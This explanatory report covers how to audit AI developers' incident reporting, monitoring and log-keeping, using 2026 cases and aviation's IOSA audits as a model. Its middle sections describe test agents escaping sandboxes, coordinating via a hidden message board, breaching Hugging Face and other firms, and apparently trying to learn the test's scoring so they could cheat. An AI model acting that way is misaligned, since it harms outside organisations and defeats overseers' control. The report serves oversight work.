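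4. **Have people read a random sample of unflagged runs.** They should not know which runs staff reported. The reviewer can mix in a few transcripts of known incidents to measure how often the readers miss one.
5. **Report unlogged activity as unknown.** A missing log is not evidence that nothing happened.

The wording of the event in the second step can decide the result. Robinson (2026) warns in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* against treating the summer's incidents as one escape repeated at several companies. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. A reviewer who counted only "escapes" would have missed Anthropic's incidents, even though agents from both companies ended up in strangers' systems.

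Grouping runs by incident matters just as much. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. If a reviewer counted each run separately, one unreported attack by 700 agents could outweigh all the other incidents that year.

Before matching begins, the company needs to promise staff, as pilots are promised, that it will not punish anyone for a missing report it finds this way.

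### An invented example

A developer has logs of 200,000 agent runs from one quarter. An outside firm carried out another 40,000 runs and sent back only the test scores. The reviewer is looking for runs in which an agent used a system or file without authorisation, and each incident involves one run.

The monitor flags 500 of the logged runs, and people confirm 100 of those as incidents. Staff file 20 valid reports, of which 15 match a confirmed incident. The other five concern real incidents that the monitor did not flag. The reporting rate among flagged incidents is therefore 15 percent.

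That leaves 199,500 unflagged runs. People read a random sample of 2,000 and find two incidents, or one per thousand. If the rest of the unflagged runs are similar, they contain about 200 incidents.

| | Staff reported it | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 195 | About 200 |
| All logged runs | 20 | About 280 | About 300 |

Staff reported 20 of about 300 incidents, so the overall reporting rate is near 7 percent. The monitor caught about a third of them.

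Because the estimate is based on only two incidents, the 95 percent interval for the number of missed incidents is wide, from roughly 24 to 720. At the low end, staff reported 16 percent of all incidents and the monitor caught 81 percent. At the high end, staff reported 2 percent and the monitor caught 12 percent. The reviewer can say with some confidence that most incidents went unreported, but would need a larger sample to tell whether the monitor is good or poor.

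If the readers had found no incidents in a sample of 2,000 runs, that would not have proved much either, because there could still have been about 300 in the unflagged runs.

An airline can estimate its total number of incidents from its reports and recordings. The same two-source method would give the developer an estimate of 100 × 20 / 15, or only about 133 incidents. That is probably too low, because staff reported 15 percent of the flagged incidents but only about 2.5 percent of the others. The developer should prefer the random sample, because it does not depend on anyone having noticed an incident.

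The readers can also miss incidents. If the reviewer hides ten known incidents among the transcripts and the readers spot eight, the estimate of 200 missed incidents rises to 250. Someone should also recheck the 400 flags that people dismissed. If a second reader examines 100 of them and finds three real incidents, there are probably about 12 in all 400.

The final report could read: "Staff reported about 7 percent of incidents in logged runs, with a plausible range of 2 to 16 percent. We do not know the rate for the outside firm's 40,000 runs." Nobody can calculate a single figure for all 240,000 runs, though an executive may want one.

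At 15 minutes per run, reading the sample takes 500 hours. The developer can use some of that time better by drawing more runs from riskier groups, such as tests with internet access. It then has to estimate a total for each group and add the totals, or the overrepresented risky runs will make the whole company look worse than it is.

### Why a random sample misses rare incidents

Anthropic's July disclosure shows how easily sampling can miss rare incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered someone else's systems. A random sample of 2,000 of those runs would have had a 92 percent chance of including none of the six. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the company would have had to review about 55,000 runs.

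Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, operated the test environment in those incidents. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. They usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools. A reader who skims only the beginning of each transcript would miss most of them.

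A developer therefore needs a targeted search as well. Anthropic limited its review to runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. A reviewer could search the network records for every connection to an unapproved address, then read the runs that made those connections in full. The random sample is still useful for finding common failures and kinds of incident that nobody thought to search for.

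### Who noticed first

Three cases from 2026 show how developers found out about serious incidents. The dates below come from the companies' own reports for OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* for Google.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: three break-ins | Google: three break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | From April | May |
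| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, while searching old runs | Irregular, while reviewing its own tests |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | Late July |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July | September, after questions from the press |

None of the companies credits an employee's report with starting its investigation.

**The Hugging Face attack.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and some used the server to reach the internet. Those agents then got into Hugging Face's systems using login details that users had accidentally made public and flaws they found in the systems.

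OpenAI had several chances to foresee this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

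Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. A team and a security tool had both picked up the behaviour, so detection had partly worked, but the information had not reached the people who could connect it. Counting alerts would therefore have made OpenAI's process look better than it was.

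Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate attacks by agents on its own infrastructure. The company says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. During the investigation, its staff found Hugging Face login details in stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those login details during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies worked out what had happened by matching their records.

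Each set of records supplied different information. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but those events did not identify the model. OpenAI's records identified the agents and their task. METR then used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to study why the agents acted as they did. It concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test scored them, so that they could cheat.

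Even this unusually large record had gaps. OpenAI supplied the data and chose the dates METR would examine. After METR pointed out that an early set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI provided a fuller one, but a small fraction of the activity was still missing. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. An auditor should ask for an independent count of the runs before accepting any set of transcripts as complete.

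**Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July.** Anthropic began searching its old tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It suspended all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The search took two days, but the earliest incident was about three months old by then, and the evidence had been in the transcripts all along. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. OpenAI also found its break-in at the Medicare portal by going back through old runs.

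The registry's automated security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done. A developer that tests its models' hacking abilities could regularly check public lists of removed packages for traces of its own test runs.

Anthropic gives no estimate of how many incidents its search might have missed. A reviewer could reread a random sample of the runs the search cleared and ask about runs outside the 141,006.

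**Google's confirmation in September.** Google's case started with the same testing firm, Irregular. During tests in May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using login details it had found online. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Google learned of this in July, when Irregular reviewed its own work after the Hugging Face disclosure. Google then investigated and informed the three companies and the federal authorities.

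The public learned of the incident only after The Wall Street Journal asked Google about it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had thought it did not need to disclose the incident publicly. According to Gulf News, this was because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Irregular had notified four developers in late July and that Google was the last to go public.

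Google also decided that the break-ins were not a case of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions, because the model had mistaken real systems for part of the test. Sydney Von Arx, head of an AI safety organisation called the Nightingale Collective, criticised the company for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly and for disclosing the incidents late. The reviewer can count the incidents without settling that argument, because an agent entered three systems without permission, which fits the definition whatever the cause. If the company decides on the cause before it counts, it can leave embarrassing incidents out of the total.

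Google depended on its testing firm, Irregular, to find the incidents. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 simulations, but that figure is hard to use without knowing how many simulations it ran. The Record points out that Irregular's post does not give the total number of incidents. A reviewer at Google should ask for both numbers.

### How much developers monitor

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had monitored their own employees' coding agents more closely than their tests. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research. Before the incidents, Anthropic wrote in a risk assessment that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. In its August post, it admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally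 run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Both companies have since expanded their monitoring. OpenAI aims to monitor every run in which a model is connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

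Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before the agent can carry it out, ends the run and alerts a person. It uses this monitor for its internal hacking tests and has a modified version for high-risk training. Its slower monitoring, which examines runs afterwards, now covers "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents, so a reviewer should ask which uses are not covered.

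OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its methods after studying this incident. A better test would be to run the monitor on incidents its designers have never seen and report how many it misses.

Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular says that most monitoring tools flag legitimate steps in a test as dangerous. Suppose 10,000 test runs include one real incident, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 100 false alarms for one real incident, and they may stop looking carefully after the first 50.

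People sometimes dismiss valid warnings. At Anthropic, monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags, so the company used those environments for longer than it should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

A claim such as "we monitor our agents" can therefore mean many things. A reviewer should ask what share of runs the monitor covers in each part of the company, whether it examines tool calls and network records as well as reasoning, how quickly it works, and how many flags people dismissed.

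### What an incident record should contain

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would try to establish what led the agent to misbehave and how training and working conditions contributed. METR would like independent researchers to carry out, or at least review, these investigations.

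To make that possible, the record has to contain more than a description of the harm. The 2026 cases suggest the following fields:

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Run number and a credential used only by that run | To identify the agent when other systems recorded only an account name |
| Exact model version and the safeguards switched on | To tell whether the released product could do the same thing |
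| Prompt and declared scope | To establish what the agent was allowed to do |
| Actual network settings | In Anthropic's tests, the prompt ruled out internet access but the connection was open |
| Tool calls, recorded outside the agent's reach | To detect a falsified transcript |
| Matching records from affected outsiders | To confirm what happened on systems the developer does not control |
| Times of the first event, first alert, first human review, decision and notice | To separate slow detection from slow escalation |
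| Who or what detected the incident | To calculate how many incidents staff reported themselves |

The last two fields are easy to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct later. Without them, a reviewer could mistake OpenAI's incident for a failure of detection alone.

### How long to keep the logs

The 2026 cases also give a rough idea of how long a developer should keep its logs. Anthropic's earliest incident was at least 85 days old when the company found it. OpenAI's first warning signs dated from 8 May, 73 days before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A developer that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the records of both. A year would be a sensible minimum for logs of tests and training, which would also let evaluators compare one model with the next.

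Customers have good reasons to object to a developer keeping all its logs that long. Their prompts may contain medical details, contracts or unpublished code, and deleted logs cannot leak or end up in court. But the three cases above all arose in tests, where there should be little or no customer data, so a developer can keep those logs for a year without also keeping customers' conversations.

For customers' own runs, a developer could delete the text after, say, 30 days and keep only a record of times, tools, destinations and the number of files changed. Even this record can reveal a good deal about a customer, for example if it shows a connection to a cancer clinic's booking system. A developer could therefore copy the airlines' gatekeeper by having one trusted person hold the key that links records to customers and destroy it on a fixed date.

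The reduced record also limits the audit. It may show that an agent deleted 400 files, but not whether the customer wanted them deleted. Readers would have to draw and read their random sample every month, before the text disappears. If some customers refuse to let anyone read their runs, the reviewer should report those runs as unknown. Customers with the most sensitive work are probably the most likely to refuse, so other customers' runs are not a fair substitute for theirs.

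Employees may object too, because a coding agent's log shows how an engineer works and how often they make mistakes. An agreement like the one pilots have on flight data would address this objection.

Logs can also be dangerous if stolen. OpenAI's investigators found working Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored. A developer can replace each password in its logs with a code that is always the same for that password but does not reveal it. Investigators could still tell that two runs had used the same stolen password. They would need a separate, well-protected copy of the original only for serious incidents.

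Outside testing firms need the same rules, because they may hold the only complete record of a run. Irregular wants companies to agree before an incident happens on how to share transcripts. The developer should put that agreement in the contract, along with how long the firm must keep its logs and how quickly it must hand them over.

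## Grading the results and using outside auditors

After the interviews, case files and log comparisons, a reviewer has to decide which requirements the company meets. Airlines have a well-tested method for this. Their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), has run the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) since 2003. IATA says more than 450 airlines are on the IOSA register.

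### How an airline joins the register

IOSA auditors work from a list of more than 900 standards and recommended practices, according to IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief*. The list covers management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo and security. An airline that misses a standard receives a finding and must correct the problem. If it misses a recommended practice, it receives an observation, which it may leave uncorrected.

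IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) sets out the rules for the audit itself. IATA takes most of its requirements from ICAO's annexes and its own publications. When it draws on both American and European regulations, it adopts the less strict version. IOSA is therefore a minimum that airlines worldwide can meet. A reviewer of one AI developer has no reason to copy this practice and should use the stricter of two legal duties that apply to the company.

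To pass a requirement, an airline must have both documented and implemented it. For example, an airline fails if its ground-handling manual tells staff to check each aircraft for dents before departure but the night shift skips the check. It also fails if every shift does the check but no manual mentions it, since the habit may disappear when experienced staff leave.

Auditors have to read manuals and records, watch people work, and interview staff, including non-managers, about each requirement they assess. Some observations are mandatory, such as watching pilots on a normal flight. IATA plans at least 30 auditor days for an airline, for example six people for five days, and chooses a week when the airline is flying. Auditors may do some of the reading and interviewing remotely, but they must also visit the headquarters or an operating base.

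Three weeks before the audit, the airline sends a list that matches each requirement to the relevant passage in its manuals. A similar list would be useful at an AI developer, where reviewers could otherwise spend half their visit searching internal wikis. Auditors must cite the document that supports each pass and explain why they marked any requirement as not applicable.

Airlines contract out a lot of work. IOSA auditors examine the contractors directly when they can and otherwise check how the airline supervises them. At an AI developer, the same rule would extend the audit to outside testing firms, which ran the tests behind several of the 2026 incidents.

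After the visit, the airline writes a corrective action plan and has to carry it out before it can join the register.

| | First registration | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a corrective action plan | Within 45 days of the closing meeting | Within 45 days of the closing meeting |
| Close every finding | Within 12 months of the closing meeting | Normally before the current registration expires |
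| Length of registration | 24 months from the closing meeting | Normally 24 months from the previous expiry date |
| If the airline is late | It cannot join on the strength of that audit | IATA removes it, unless it accepts that there are extenuating circumstances |

A first registration lasts 24 months from the closing meeting, so an airline that takes a year to fix its problems has only a year left on the register, which gives it a reason to act quickly. Before closing a finding, IATA must verify the correction and record how it did so, why it chose that method, and what evidence it saw. At renewal, IATA sometimes accepts a temporary fix for up to 180 days, but adds a note to the airline's public entry.

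IATA discourages airlines from advertising an audit with no findings as the mark of success. An AI developer's board should be equally wary of a perfect result, because an audit can also produce no findings if it is short or the auditors are timid.

Registered airlines have an audit every two years. They must also tell IATA within 30 days about any accident or serious incident, new type of aircraft, takeover or serious financial trouble, and IATA can then order an extra audit at the airline's expense. Two years between audits is too long for an AI developer, so an outside auditor would need a similar right to return after a serious incident or a major release.

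### What IATA changed in 2024

For its first 20 years, IOSA had auditors check every requirement at every airline. As airlines got better at complying, each further audit improved safety less, according to *What the future holds for IOSA* (2023), an article by the insurance broker Gallagher. During 2024, IATA switched to what it calls risk-based audits.

The first change was to tailor the scope of renewal audits to each airline. IATA rates each requirement as high, medium or low priority based on links to accidents, how well airlines have complied in the past, and expert opinion (Ngai, 2025, *IATA Safety Risk Management Framework*). It then adjusts the ratings for the airline's operations, recent safety events and audit history. If aircraft are running off runways more often worldwide, auditors examine the related standards in depth. They may postpone checking a less critical requirement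 that the airline has met in several audits in a row. Airlines joining for the first time still get a full audit.

IATA wanted to replace a "one-size-fits-all" audit, and regulators wanted to get away from "box ticking", according to IATA's *IOSA Risk-based Approach Reference Paper*. But a requirement that auditors seldom check can lapse unnoticed. Past accidents are also a poor guide to new hazards, especially with AI, where a new model may fail in a way no earlier one did. A reviewer who tailors the scope to a developer should also check a few low-priority requirements at random. IATA shows the priority ratings only to auditors, which makes it harder for airlines to prepare just for the important questions, and a reviewer can likewise withhold the ratings from developers.

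IATA also stopped using accredited audit firms for IOSA audits and now engages the auditors directly, to make their work more consistent. If two firms judge the same evidence differently, airlines on the same register have been held to different standards. The disadvantage is that IATA now writes the standards, trains the auditors, runs the audits and keeps the register, so the process no longer includes a separate firm that might disagree with it.

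The third change was the maturity assessment. A tick showed that an airline had passed, but not how well its system worked. Auditors now also grade the safety management system and a few important programmes, including flight data analysis, pilot training and fatigue management. IATA's reference paper illustrates this with a scale from "Low" to "Leading".

Under IATA's *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023), an airline can pass at any maturity level as long as it conforms to the standards. This probably makes airlines more open with auditors, because admitting a weakness carries no penalty. IATA has suggested that airlines with high grades might one day need less frequent audits. That would reward good work, but it would also give airlines a reason to argue over their grades.

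Partner airlines may not see the grade. Gallagher expected the maturity assessment to inform partners and regulators as well as the airline. But under the 2024 manual, auditors report it separately to the airline, and the sharing rules cover only the main audit report and the airline's profile. A partner may therefore learn that an airline passed but not that its safety management system is weak.

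IATA's *Industry Assessment Programs* (2025), a paper for ICAO's assembly, reports that IATA had carried out more than 200 risk-based audits by August 2025 and that these found more failures to meet the standards than earlier audits had. IATA attributes the increase to the better method. It gives no figures for the increase, so outsiders cannot check this, but if IATA is right, the old audits were recording requirements as met when airlines did not meet them. An AI developer's board should likewise expect its first thorough audit to find more problems than earlier, lighter reviews did.

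### What the accident figures can show

IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, and registered airlines had 30 of them (*2025 Full Year Accident Update*, 2026).

| | Registered airlines | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2024 | 31 | 23 |
| Accidents per million flights in 2024 | 1.09 | About 2.4 |
| Accidents in 2025 | 30 | 21 |
| Accidents per million flights in 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
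| Flights in 2025 | About 30.5 million | About 8.2 million |

The flight totals and the 2024 rate for other airlines follow from IATA's published figures.

In 2025, airlines not on the IOSA registry had accidents 2.6 times as often as registered airlines. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this, since the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 times. IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* presents a similar comparison as showing IOSA's positive results. But the figures show only that registered airlines are safer on average, not that the audit made them safer.

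One difference between registered and unregistered airlines is the aircraft they fly. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. IATA says unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, but its own totals don't support "mainly". Even if unregistered airlines had flown all of that year's turboprop flights, about 3.7 million, those would have made up only 45 percent of their flights.

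Even so, the type of aircraft could matter a great deal. If unregistered airlines flew all the turboprops, and each type of aircraft had its average accident rate, unregistered airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered ones 1.03. That difference is most of the actual gap. The true effect is smaller because registered airlines fly turboprops too. Turboprops flown by IATA members, nearly all of which are registered, averaged 1.16 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with 3.70 for all turboprops. Something besides the type of aircraft must therefore separate the two groups.

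Geography is one possible explanation. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.16 for those based in North Asia. Runways, weather, air traffic control and government oversight all differ between regions, and an airline's auditors can do little about them. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of that year's accidents.

Registered airlines are also a selected group. IATA members must be registered to keep their membership, and many other airlines register because partners ask them to. An airline that already has good managers and enough money can pass more easily. If a government suspends an airline's operating certificate, IATA suspends its registration too, so some of the most troubled airlines leave the group.

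Unregistered airlines have also become safer. Between 2013 and 2022, their five-year average fell 42 percent, from 4.07 to 2.37 accidents per million flights, according to the IATA data that Gallagher reproduces. The average for registered airlines fell 54 percent, from 1.90 to 0.88. Better aircraft and airports probably helped both groups. The larger fall among registered airlines is consistent with a benefit from the audit, but it could also come from changes in which airlines were registered. IATA has since revised its definition of an accident, so the 2025 figures are not directly comparable with these.

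Deaths are an even less reliable measure. IATA calculates a fatality risk, in which an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half an accident. For unregistered airlines, this risk was zero per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. Judged by deaths in 2024 alone, unregistered airlines would have looked safer than registered ones. Serious incidents at AI developers are also rare, and there are far fewer developers than airlines, so a comparison of audited and unaudited developers would be even less reliable.

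A better study would follow the same airlines before and after they joined, compare them with similar airlines that joined later, and adjust for aircraft and region. No such independent study appears to be available. The best argument for IOSA is still that its auditors find specific problems and airlines have to fix them.

### Can a trade association audit its own members?

IATA represents more than 370 airlines, and those airlines pay it for their audits. Members must be registered, so a member removed from the register may also lose its membership. IATA therefore has a financial reason to be lenient, and it has more control over the audits than it did before 2025.

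The IATA manual contains some protections. It bars auditors who have consulted for the airline on matters within the audit's scope in the past two years, have a financial interest in it or have close family there. The airline may reject one proposed auditor without giving a reason, but no more than one. The airline must pay the full cost before the audit goes ahead, so it cannot withhold payment until it sees the result. A quality assurance programme, separate from the managers who run IOSA, reviews selected reports.

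All of these protections are internal to IATA, so the public has to trust it. Anyone can look up whether an airline is registered, but the audit report belongs to the airline, and even a regulator needs the airline's permission to get it from IATA. IATA may publish statistics from the reports only if they identify no airline.

Before selling seats on a partner airline's flights, an airline can ask to read the partner's IOSA report instead of sending its own auditors. It has good reason to read the report carefully, because its own customers will be on board. Under IATA's rules, it is as responsible for relying on the report as if it had done the audit itself. IATA says this sharing has saved airlines more than 6,400 audits, and that more than 30 authorities and other organisations also have agreements to use IOSA results alongside their own checks.

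The conflict of interest makes IOSA a poor substitute for a government inspector, but its audits are useful to airlines and regulators that can read the reports and would suffer if the reports were wrong. An audit of an AI developer could work similarly. If 20 banks use the same coding agent, they could share one thorough audit of how its developer handles incidents. That would serve them better than 20 questionnaires, as long as they can read the findings and not just see the developer's name on a list.

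### Grading one requirement at an AI developer

IOSA's test of whether a process is documented and implemented works for an AI developer, but it doesn't show whether the process achieves its purpose, so a reviewer can add a grade for that. The table shows how four grades apply to this requirement: "Staff and contractors can report an AI incident confidentially, and a trained person triages every report within 24 hours."

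| Grade | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Absent | The company has no confidential channel and no time limit. People tell their manager or nobody. |
| Documented only | A written procedure describes the channel and the 24-hour limit, but some staff cannot use the channel, managers can see who reported, or reports wait unread. |
| Implemented | People in every department know the channel and can use it, the reporter's name stays hidden, and records show that triage is on time. |
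| Effective | Staff also report a good share of the incidents that the logs reveal, nobody suffers for reporting, and the reports lead to corrections that work. |

"Implemented" corresponds to a pass in IOSA. "Effective" is closer to what the maturity assessment looks for.

The four grades leave out a common case at young companies, in which people follow a good practice that nobody has written down. For example, engineers may all report problems to one trusted colleague, who replies within the hour. IOSA would fail this, and a reviewer should too, because the practice would end if that colleague left. But the reviewer should say in the finding that the company only has to write the practice down and train a deputy.

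Suppose a developer has a written procedure that meets the requirement and received 40 reports through its channel last quarter. Before looking at the files, the reviewer decides that at least 95 percent of reports must be triaged within 24 hours and that no serious report may be late. Staff triaged 38 of the 40 on time, and the two late reports, which arrived on a Saturday, were minor. The company narrowly passes the part on timing because exactly 95 percent of its reports were on time and no serious report was late.

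The reviewer then interviews 14 employees and six contractors. All the employees know about the channel, but four of the contractors have never heard of it, and none of the contractors can open the form from their accounts. The reviewer also asks an engineering manager to open a recent report, and the software displays the name of the person who filed it.

The overall grade should be the lowest grade for any part of the requirement, because averaging the grades might give a respectable mark to a reporting channel that exposes the people who use it. In this case the grade is "documented only", and the finding could read: "Contractors cannot use the confidential channel, and managers can see the names of people who report. Triage meets the time limit."

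Two weeks later, the company has opened the form to contractors, told them about it and hidden the names of people who file reports. The reviewer files a test report from a contractor's account, asks the same manager to find out who sent it, and interviews several more contractors. If the manager can't identify the sender and the contractors now know about the form, the grade rises to "implemented".

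The reviewer needs the comparison with agent logs to find out whether the channel is effective. Suppose it shows that staff reported only 7 percent of the incidents in the logged runs. The company meets the requirement as written, but its channel misses most incidents, and the reviewer should find out why.

No established figure exists for a good reporting rate, so the developer and the reviewer should agree on a target for serious incidents before the next audit. The reviewer should then give the board the actual rate along with the grade. If the developer has too few logs for a comparison, the reviewer should write "effectiveness unknown" instead of guessing.

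A reporting channel that received no reports is also hard to grade. The reviewer can send a test report at two in the morning and see how long triage takes. The test shows whether the channel works, but not whether anyone would use it.

A developer should pass a first audit only if every requirement is graded "implemented". The reviewer should grade effectiveness separately, much as IATA does with maturity, but unlike IATA should put both results in the same report. A board or customer that sees only the pass could easily think that staff report most incidents.

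### Who could audit AI developers

IOSA has one set of standards, trained auditors and a public register. AI developers have nothing comparable, but lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed several kinds of outside check.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside check | What to ask about incident handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Must the auditor test the incident process or only the company's published framework? |
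| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Outsiders who work inside the developer | May they read incident files as well as test models? |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | Does the audit cover staff reports and escalation as well as monitoring? |
| AVERI's proposals | None | Independent auditors with access to confidential information | Has the developer put the incident process in the scope? |

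**Illinois SB 315.** Annual audits would suit AI developers much better than IOSA's two-year cycle. But they may give little attention to incident handling if the auditor checks a company only against its own safety framework. A developer that wants to be ready for 2028 could have an outsider test its incident process in 2027, while a bad result is still private and there is time to fix the problems.

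**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could watch an incident unfold, while an annual auditor would have to reconstruct it months later. They could see, for example, whether the engineer on call stops a test when an alarm goes off. But the title alone does not guarantee access to incident files. IATA's ban on recent consultants would be sensible here, as would a limit on how long each evaluator stays, to keep their perspective fresh.

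**The White House accord.** Of the four arrangements, the accord that six AI companies signed in September has the clearest connection to incident handling. Its provisions on monitoring and on fixing problems cover the beginning and end of the incident process. The companies should make the auditor's contract cover the steps in between, including confidential reports, triage, escalation and notices to outsiders. Even then, a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still claim to have complied with the accord.

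The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Its 2026 proposals include four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide, while IATA's maturity levels describe how good the airline is. A report on an AI developer needs both, because a rating of "Effective" means little if the auditor spent two days reading documents that the company had selected.

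AVERI wants auditors to examine companies' practices as well as their models, so its approach could also cover how companies handle incidents. A reviewer could apply this approach now by stating, next to each grade, how long the check took, which records the company withheld, and whether the auditor or the company chose the sample.

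## How such audits go wrong and how to notice

Airlines and regulators with complete safety management systems have overlooked dangers already in their own records. The cases below come from American aviation, where investigators could examine those records afterwards. An AI developer could fail in the same ways, and a reviewer can test for each kind of failure.

### Known problems stay open

In January 2018, the FAA learned that Southwest Airlines was giving its pilots wrong figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft. Workers counted bags by hand, and a gate agent typed the totals into a computer. An aircraft outside its weight or balance limits can be dangerous on take-off and landing. DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) reports more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019.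 The monthly number was falling, but errors above 1,500 pounds still occurred 7 to 24 times a month, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

Southwest used its safety management system (SMS) to analyse the problem and concluded that errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA did not accept this as a definition of accurate data, but it adopted 1,500 pounds as the threshold for reporting violations. It also accepted repeated self-disclosures under a programme that requires an airline to stop the violation immediately. It then closed its investigation without enforcement action, although Southwest had not solved the problem. The FAA's principal inspector accepted all this because Southwest had rated the risk as low. An SMS is meant to find dangers that the regulations miss, but here the inspector let a risk assessment excuse a violation of the regulations.

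Southwest had also bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. Approving such an aircraft normally takes three to four weeks, but people certifying aircraft on the FAA's behalf approved 71 of the 88 on the day the repair station inspected them. They relied on the airline's summaries instead of reading the full records. After FAA inspectors raised concerns, Southwest checked 32 of the aircraft overnight and found nothing wrong, but more thorough inspections later found undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs on 24 of the first 39 aircraft.

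Southwest said it had fixed the weight and data problems and had already done extensive maintenance on 80 of the 88 aircraft, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020). The airline also rejected the criticism of its safety culture. The repairs do not address the main criticism, that it kept flying the aircraft before anyone knew their condition.

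A risk rating can also determine who hears about a problem. American Airlines flew an aircraft for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. According to DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021), the airline filed this under "accident or incident" and rated the risk as moderate, so a director could approve the response. If the airline had filed it under "airworthiness", the rating could have been serious, which would have required a vice president's review. American rated 141 of 193 findings as low or very low risk. In one "very low" case, a mechanic had recorded tyre pressure checks without using a gauge. The airline listed the possible consequence as poor tracking of gauges, not a badly inflated tyre.

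An AI developer can reason the same way about its monitors. Suppose its safety framework requires a monitor on every test environment, but three environments have none. The team may rate this as low risk because nobody has seen an incident in those three. But incidents there could have gone unseen because the monitors were missing, so the team should add them rather than treat the lack of reports as evidence of safety.

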